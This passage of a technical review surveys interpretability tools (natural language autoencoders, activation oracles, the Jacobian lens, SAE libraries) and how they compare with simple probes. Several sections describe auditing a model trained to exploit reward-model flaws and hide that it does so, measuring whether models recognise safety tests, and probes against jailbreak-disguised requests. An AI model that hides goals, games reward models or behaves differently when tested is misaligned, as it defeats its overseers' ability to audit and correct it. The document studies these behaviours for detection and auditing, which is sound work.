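The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to write a description and a placeholder token. The activation, scaled to a fixed length, replaces the placeholder's input vector. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned linear map that converts its last activation into the reconstruction. Each NLA therefore covers a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

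Plain copies of the model are a poor starting point because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. To give it a warm start, the team cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learned to write each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. After this step, explained variance is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

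The summaries are only Opus 4.5's guesses, based on the text and not on the activation. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to reduce the reconstruction error directly. In the team's NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with below-average errors more likely. For example, if four explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, training favours the first two. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty also limits how far the verbalizer's word choices can drift, which helps keep the text readable.

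Explained variance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reaches 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a similar score of at least 0.65, but the two figures are hard to compare because the models and layers differ and the NLA figure does not account for differences in the activations' lengths. The reconstructor is also a language model, so it may be able to fill in details, such as grammar, that are missing from the explanation.

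Better reconstruction made the explanations more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one test of whether explanations contain known properties of a text, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning.

### Editing a planned rhyme

An explanation can be informative without reflecting anything the model uses. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits, which suggests the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line.

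The team then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The difference between them, **Δ**, gave a direction for steering the model at the line break:

$$\mathbf{h} \to \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\Delta} \rVert}$$

When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

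The edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the new explanation contained it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave one, although the user asked for an odd number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. This increased the share of odd answers more than steering in a random direction did, though the edit changed only the consequence of choosing an even number. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

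### From explanations to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the explanations from five such conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. References to that language appeared long before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to infer from slight cues that the user's first language was not English. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and later found such examples.

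The discovery is much better evidence than the explanations alone, because the researchers could check the data directly. They recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses that other methods can test. In another case, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

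### The auditing benchmark

In these cases, the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. They also tested whether an automated auditor could use an NLA to uncover a hidden goal. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 such flaws. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

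The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target and, depending on the test, use an NLA or an SAE, or search the training data. To succeed, it had to show that the target knew about the flaws as a documented phenomenon, so a list of odd habits was not enough. Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that the team had adjusted to match the team's own grades on 22 of them.

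Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations then linked this to known biases in reward models. The SAE's latents revealed individual habits but not the idea connecting them, and they did not reliably help in any version of the test.

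The NLA also raised the win rate when the auditor could search all the training data, but it gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the text from the target's initial training. There, a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

Two design choices favoured the NLA. The team trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from those documents. This is a fair advantage, since an auditor could do the same with a real model. The choice of layer is a bigger problem, because the team used one where earlier work had found signs of the hidden goal. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor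 examining an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model detects them and behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined explanations for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness if at least one explanation referred to a test.

By this measure, Anthropic found awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The rate for real conversations on its website was below 1%. In the destructive-action runs, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test.

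Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so the team checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 benchmarks, though some differences were small enough to be chance. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model recognises one. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

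### Why good reconstruction does not make every sentence true

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, invented details presented as fact. For example, the explanation for the rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To study such errors, the team ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts. Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims it could check against each text, judged whether they were true and rated how specific they were.

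Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations or other details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims that also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the team treats repetition as a sign of reliability.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. This can happen because a false claim can still help reconstruction if it points to the right topic. Suppose the activation (0.8, 0.6) represents Korean history at strength 0.8 and an upcoming quotation at strength 0.6, and the explanation is "The text cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. A quotation comes next." The text never cites that source, but if the reconstructor turns the explanation into (0.8, 0.6), the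 error is zero. Without the false sentence, the reconstructor might produce (0, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.64. Training would therefore favour keeping the sentence.

The team's experiments fit this account. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated false claims. These differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims. Contradictory sentences can all help the reconstructor, even though at least one must be false. Rewriting explanations to make them coherent, which included removing contradictions, substantially lowered explained variance.

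Another concern is that the two models might develop a private code that doesn't depend on the text's ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of this. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly.

All these checks concern claims about the input text. Claims about the model's plans or suspicions are much harder to verify, and they are the ones auditors care about most. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer a plausible plan that the activation does not contain. SAEs and simple probes are less able to invent information this way, although the written description of a latent can still be wrong.

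### Paying for every activation

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips (576 GPU-hours) and raised explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71. The GPU-hours are for one layer and exclude the warm start. For comparison, training one of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* dictionaries took about a day on eight older chips.

The two methods differ more in how much computation they take to use. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of transcripts much longer than this, or to run an NLA on every token while a model is training. An SAE only has to encode each activation, and an analyst can then look up existing descriptions of the active latents.

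EleutherAI's pipeline uses about 38,000 tokens to describe and test one latent, or about 10 billion for a dictionary of 262,000 latents. An NLA could explain 20 million activations with the same number of tokens, enough for 2,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. Above roughly that number of activations, the dictionary needs fewer tokens. The break-even point in computing time is probably lower, because most of the pipeline's tokens are input, and generating a token takes longer than reading one. This comparison leaves out the computation for training either method and for finding the texts that activate each latent.

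For a few audits, using an NLA can therefore avoid describing millions of latents that nobody will look up. In continuous monitoring, a dictionary's descriptions are written once and reused. Checks on them can be reused too, because a tested description of a latent remains useful as long as the model and the dictionary stay the same, while every NLA explanation contains new claims to check.

### Activation oracles

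An auditor with a specific question may not need a complete explanation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each activation, and the program adds the activations to the oracle's residual stream at those positions.

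The training data came from three kinds of task:

- questions about a system prompt, which the oracle answers from activations collected during a conversation
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing text-classification datasets
- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations, which needs no labels

Training an oracle on about a million examples took 10 hours on one H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on newer H200 chips for Llama 3.3 70B. The oracle for the 70B model took less than a sixth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning took for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

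One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On another test, in which models followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from models with secrets, so what they learned generalized beyond the training tasks. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles' answers are often wrong and don't include any indication of uncertainty.

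A correct answer can also come from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a problem for evaluation and proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers and tokens, and a stronger signal from the injected activations. Karvonen and colleagues reduced the problem in one test by training models on facts about fictional people and then giving those models only a person's name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training.

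Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned NLA verbalizers into oracles. These did better than oracles with no earlier training on activations, but first training an oracle to reproduce earlier tokens, a simpler task, often worked about as well and took less computation. Rewording a question could change an oracle's score by 10 percentage points. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess "yes", whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without being asked about it.

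### Directions linked to single words

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a method that needs less compute and produces a list of words instead of sentences. Anthropic presented the work in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and reasoning. Anthropic looked for a part of a language model with a similar function and took no position on whether models have experiences.

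Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the final layer at the same token and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this matrix by *W*_U, which converts the final layer into scores for output tokens, gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, the program ranks the tokens by

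$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h})\big)$$

A word ranks high if the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce it now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from how the model uses a concept in any one prompt.

A typical activation from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 25 active word directions. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could explain. Excluding latents that merely promote the next token, at most about 15% of SAE latents aligned with a few word directions. Many of the others represented details such as a loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range.

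The part of a concept's direction that can be built from word directions is small, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's direction into a part built from word directions, which accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part for that of another concept moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. In another experiment, removing the most active word directions reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero but hardly affected simple classification.

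The low share of variance is consistent with the NLA's explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8, because a reconstructor can recover much more of an activation from several paragraphs than a sum of 25 word directions can represent.

Reading an activation with the lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer and a conversion into token scores, so it is practical for large numbers of transcripts. But the lens can only show single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list of words does not show how the concepts relate. In roughly the first third of the layers, the output is mostly unreadable. The researchers also warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the word directions.

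The paper also applied the lens to a model with a hidden goal, taken from the same study as the NLA benchmark's target. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, but never appeared for a model without the hidden goal. This test was easier than the NLA benchmark because the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" and "bias" among more ordinary words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

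## Qwen-Scope: using a feature library, and how simpler methods compare

NLAs and the Jacobian lens work without a dictionary, so the case for building one depends on whether it lets people do things that simpler tools don't. Alibaba's Qwen Team has published the widest range of uses for a single library. Its April 2026 paper on *Qwen-Scope* applies the dictionaries to model development tasks, such as sorting training data and correcting unwanted model behavior. Other groups have compared SAEs directly with simpler methods, and the SAEs mostly did worse.

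### What the library contains

Qwen-Scope has 14 sets of TopK SAEs for seven models, with two SAEs for every layer, trained on the residual stream. Five of the models are dense and two are mixture-of-experts models. In each dense model, the two SAEs for a layer have the same width, between 32,768 and 81,920 latents depending on the model, and keep either 50 or 100 latents active. In each mixture-of-experts model, every layer has a narrow SAE with 32,768 latents (50 active) and a wide one with 131,072 (100 active). Six of the models are base versions, and Qwen3.5-27B is a chat version.

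Alibaba Cloud reports training the dictionaries on 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for the first *Gemma Scope*. For the widest dictionaries, that is about 3,800 tokens per latent, three times what the replay study recommends for Llama 3.1 8B. Average reconstruction may therefore be fine, but a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear only about five times. The paper doesn't report explained variance or loss increase for any dictionary.

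The team presents five main applications besides steering:

| Task | How the team chose latents | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a benchmark's redundancy | counted all active latents | none |
| Classify toxic text | contrasted toxic and clean texts | none |
| Reduce language switching | contrasted languages | ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, another penalty |
| Reduce endless repetition | compared early and late repeats of a token | ordinary reinforcement learning |
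| Write safety training data | read descriptions | random synthetic data, more real data |

Of the five uses, only the safety data required descriptions of any of the library's 37 million latents.

### Estimating redundancy from active latents

A benchmark is redundant if a small sample of its questions ranks models in the same order as the full set. Measuring redundancy directly requires running many models on the benchmark. The Qwen Team tries to estimate it from a single model and its SAE.

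For each question, the program lists the latents that are active on the last token. Let *F* be the number of different latents that the whole benchmark of *N* questions activates, and *c*ₙ the average share of them that a random sample of *n* questions activates. The redundancy score is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

Suppose three questions activate latents {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. On average, one question covers 67% of the three latents and two cover 89%. All three cover 100%, so the score is 2.56/3, or 0.85. If each question instead activated two latents that no other question activated, the shares would be 33%, 67% and 100%, and the score would be 2/6, or 0.33.

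To test the score, the team ranked 26 pretraining checkpoints on 17 benchmarks and measured how well random samples of questions reproduced each full ranking. This direct measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the SAE score.

Part of that correlation may come from the number of questions. In a larger benchmark, even a small fraction of the questions gives a stable ranking, and each new question is less likely to activate a new latent. Size can't explain all of the correlation, since GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, scores as more redundant than a general-knowledge benchmark with 3,000 questions. But the team didn't report how well the number of questions or the similarity of their wording would predict redundancy without an SAE. The checkpoints differ mainly in training time and data mixture, so the result may not carry over to ranking finished models from different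 companies.

The team also compares benchmarks by the latents they share. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap correlated at 0.68 with how similarly the benchmarks scored the checkpoints, or 0.76 after the team controlled for general ability. The Qwen Team concludes that a test suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because MATH doesn't activate more than a third of GSM8K's latents. Some of the overlap could also be chance, since the two percentages imply that MATH activates about six times as many latents as GSM8K.

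### Classifying toxic text with a few latents

For toxic text, the team wanted a classifier that needs no further training once the SAE exists. It used about 5,000 labelled texts in each of 13 languages, with 4,000 for choosing latents and 1,000 for testing, half of them toxic. A latent's score is the share of toxic texts on which it fires anywhere, minus the share of clean texts on which it does:

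$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

The program keeps the one to ten highest-scoring latents in a layer and labels a text toxic if any of them fires. For example, a latent that fires on 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones has a score of 0.65. Used alone on a balanced test, it would have an F1 score of 0.80 (F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flagged texts that are toxic). If a second latent catches half of the missed toxic texts but flags another 5% of clean ones, F1 rises to 0.87. Each added latent can bring more false alarms, so a longer list isn't always better.

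In English, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.67 for calling every text toxic. The team picked the best layer using the test texts, which makes the result slightly optimistic, but choosing the layer whose top latent had the highest score Δ usually gave nearly the same result. Using only a tenth of the examples to choose latents kept about 99% of the performance.

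The latents chosen for English also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They did worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. When the program chose latents separately for each language, its choices overlapped most in the middle layers and between related languages. This suggests that the models represent toxicity partly in a way shared across languages and partly in a way specific to each.

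Tracing each alarm to a latent and a token helps someone who has to review the decisions. But the team didn't train an ordinary probe on the same labelled examples, so its results don't show that the SAE improves accuracy or saves labels.

### Training against unwanted language switching

Multilingual models occasionally put Chinese words into an English answer. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model good answers but gives it no direct signal against such switches. The Qwen Team set out to create that signal by looking for latents that are much more active on one language than on all others. The Chinese latent's value before the activation function rose over the tokens leading up to a switch. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switches rarer, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect.

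The team then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For text in language *j*, where the unwanted language has the latents *S*, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(\mathbf{x}) - \alpha_j\big)\right]$$

Here *f*ₛ is the latent's value before the activation function and α_j is its average on text in language *j*. If the Chinese latent averages −2 on English text and reaches 1 on some token, the penalty is 3. If the latent is at −3, the penalty is zero. A threshold of zero would be too lenient, because the latent could rise well above its usual level without penalty.

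The table shows the percentage of responses containing the unwanted language after fine-tuning on the larger of two datasets.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning | With another penalty | With SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
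| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The SAE penalty did best in every row, though its lead was small for Chinese in the larger model. On the smaller dataset, reinforcement learning was slightly better in one case (0.06% against 0.07% for Russian in Qwen3-8B). *SASFT* (2025), the earlier paper that introduced the method, reports that the penalty at least halved switching in 23 of 30 cases. For Qwen3-8B, scores on general benchmarks changed by −2.9 to +2.4 points, so the penalty may have side effects.

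This is the Qwen Team's strongest evidence that a dictionary is useful in practice, because the method beat serious alternatives. But it doesn't show how much the SAE contributed. The paper doesn't specify what the other penalty acts on, and a language direction found without an SAE might work just as well.

The penalty is less suitable for endless repetition, because the latents that fire when a model gets stuck repeating itself also fire when a user asks it to repeat a question. Suppressing them could damage normal behaviour. Instead, the team used reinforcement learning and steered the model into repeating itself in one answer of each group, so that training taught it to avoid doing so. Endless repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested.

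### Writing safety data from descriptions

To write safety data, the team had a language model read descriptions of latents and judge which were relevant to safety. The team then looked for relevant latents that its existing examples never activated, generated prompts from their descriptions, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended latent. This last check catches many wrong descriptions with little extra work.

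Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 4,000 real and 4,000 of these synthetic safety examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples and 72% when the synthetic half was written without targeting latents. Fine-tuning on 120,000 real examples gave 78.75%, and Alibaba Cloud claims from this comparison that the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient.

However, safety accuracy is the average over harmful and harmless requests. Compared with the 8,000 real examples, the targeted data reduced refusals of harmless requests from 34.5% to 20.5%, but harmful requests succeeded slightly more often (24% instead of 22%). The whole gain therefore came from fewer unnecessary refusals, which is useful but doesn't show that the model became better at resisting attacks.

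### Latents against ordinary probes

The toxicity experiment lacks a baseline that a study from the year before examined. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or happy tweets. It mainly used Gemma 2 9B and the first *Gemma Scope* library. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and learned a weight for each.

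Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score will produce an apparent advantage by luck. To avoid this, the group simulated two users who pick a method for each task using validation data and only then see the test score. One could choose from five standard methods, including logistic regression on the activation, and the other could also choose SAE probes. If SAE probes are useful, the second user should get better test scores on average.

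With plenty of balanced data, the second user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly lower scores. On average, SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when the training set had as few as two examples, the classes were very unequal, or up to half of the labels were flipped. The group tested these settings because SAEs seemed more likely to help when data are poor, since a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

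*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the group found a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. An ordinary probe would therefore probably at least match Qwen's toxicity classifier, although nobody has compared the two on the same models and texts.

### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe how they tested probes for detecting whether a user of Gemma 2 9B wants help with something harmful. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contains. The final test used different datasets and kinds of disguise from those in the training set.

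The ordinary linear probe generalised better than the SAE latents, although the team had expected a few latents to do better by capturing the essential concepts. The probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new disguises. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data well. About 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new disguises. Further training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

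Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation lowered its score by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the new disguises. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered for generalising, so choosing better latents from the same dictionary could not have fully solved the problem.

Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered negative results from other groups and known defects such as absorption, and found the lack of clear successes worrying after so much investment in the field. They gave basic SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others. They still held this position when they released new dictionaries for Gemma 3, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

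### Steering and detection on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the results that influenced DeepMind. The benchmark uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The supervised methods learn each concept from 144 labelled examples, half of which express it. In the detection test, a method must recognise the concept in new texts, including some that use a related word in another sense.

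In the steering test, the model has to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

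Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best methods for detecting a concept was very simple. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs did worse than this method at both steering and detection.

If someone can name a concept in advance, a purpose-made direction for it costs about as little as a tested description of a latent, and it doesn't require a dictionary. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, so the training examples for one concept cost under a cent. In the earlier calculation, describing and testing one latent with EleutherAI's pipeline cost 1.3 cents.

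AxBench may understate how well SAE latents can steer a model, because its concepts come from automatic descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents. A latent with a wrong description will fail even if it would steer well towards something else, and what activates a latent is often a poor guide to what the latent promotes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled latents with a supervised procedure instead. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. The result suggests that poor selection and labelling caused much of the failure, but fixing them this way requires supervision, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

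### Whether detection is the right test

In a discussion of DeepMind's post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that probing doesn't test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, probes on a few latents might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs in particular. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. They could then remove a misleading cue, such as a person's gender in a classifier for professions, even without labelled data that isolate it. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words did well on that task.

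A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they fail where a linear probe succeeds. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. A linear probe would learn the labels' version, while an SAE might find the model's. The SAE could then reveal more about the model but be less accurate on the test. DeepMind's experiment can't distinguish this from a bad dictionary.

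### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a broader defence of SAEs. They point out that in the studies with negative results, researchers choose a concept first and then try to detect it, steer with it or remove it. There are many good ways to do this. SAEs should be more useful for finding concepts that researchers don't already know, such as what makes people click on a headline.

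The main example is a method that trains an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. The method picks the latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks, and a language model describes only those. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

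Peng and colleagues also explain why faulty latents do less harm here. If a latent misses half of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it misses them too. But a researcher who only needs the latent to suggest a hypothesis can relabel all the headlines without the SAE and test the hypothesis on those labels.

This argument covers false leads, which a researcher can reject, but a researcher has no way to notice a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, three of four SAE designs missed more than 90% of the true features.

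SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Smith and colleagues used a latent for question marks to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions, and they doubt they would have found this flaw using linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Anthropic's auditing benchmark is a harder test because the auditor didn't know the model's hidden goal. SAE latents did not reliably help the auditor. An NLA did, though it was tested at a layer that favoured it.

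The distinction between known and unknown concepts isn't absolute either. Qwen's language penalty acts on a concept that anyone could name in advance, yet it beat the alternatives in nearly every case. The headline study used an SAE trained on embeddings of the texts it analyzed, not a library covering every layer of a language model. It supports using SAEs to explore a dataset, but gives little reason to describe every latent before someone has a question.
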